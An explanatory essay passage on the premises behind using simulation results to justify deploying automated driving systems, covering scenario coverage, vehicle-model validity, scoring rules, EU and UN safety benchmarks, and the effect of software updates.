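A developer who uses passes in simulation to justify deployment assumes that the test scenarios cover what the vehicle will encounter, that the models are valid in those scenarios, that the pass/fail rule identifies safe driving, and that the deployed vehicle runs the software that was tested.

Coverage is the hardest of these to establish. Suppose 98% of real cut-ins fall within the tested ranges and the ADS avoids a collision in all of them, but it hits the other car in 10% of the rest. It would then collide in one of every 500 cut-ins despite a perfect test record, and more runs inside the same ranges would not reveal the problem.

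Developers can reply that they choose where the vehicle drives. An ADS that operates in one city on roads with low speed limits faces a smaller range of situations, and records of local driving and crashes help to identify situations the developers missed. This reply is good for situations that people already encounter, but weaker for mistakes that only an ADS would make or for drivers who behave differently around a driverless car. Monitoring after deployment can find some of these cases, but only once the vehicle is exposed to them.

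An invalid model poses a different danger because its error can affect every run. The point mass with instant brakes passed all 1,075 required cut-ins, and a million more runs would not have exposed the missing delay. Testers usually validate the model on a track and add a safety margin. At a speed difference of 10 m/s, an extra 3 m would cover a missing delay of 0.3 s. But to choose the margin, testers need to know roughly how large the error could be, which requires measurements. With such measurements, the premise is defensible for ordinary driving on dry roads, but there is much less published evidence for emergency manoeuvres on slippery roads.

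Even a perfect simulation can be scored with a poor rule. A "no contact" rule favors an ADS that brakes hard at every shadow, although cars behind may then hit it. A rule that excuses unavoidable collisions is too lenient, because it covers only the ADS's behavior after another car cuts in. An ADS that drives too fast beside a slow queue can therefore make a collision unavoidable and still have it excused.

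Using several rules together deals with much of this. A tester can also count hard braking, measure the distance to following cars and start each run early enough to include the approach. The choice of a standard of comparison remains. The EU definition refers to a "manually driven vehicle", which could include one driven by someone tired or drunk. The UN's benchmark, a competent and careful driver, is stricter. The same simulated injury rate could meet the EU's standard and fail the UN's, and improving the physics would not settle which standard is right.

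The last premise is no longer true once the developer updates the software. Scanlon and colleagues tested the February 2021 version, and their results do not automatically apply to later versions.

Simulation has its clearest advantage over road testing when the software is updated, because a developer can rerun every scenario on the new version and compare the verdicts. But the earlier validation of the vehicle model may not apply to the new version. If the previous version braked for a cut-in and the new one swerves, a point mass is no longer adequate, and the developer needs a better vehicle model and new track tests for that manoeuvre. A change to the car can also make the earlier validation inapplicable, even with the same software, because different tyres or a heavier load alter the grip and balance assumed in the simulator.
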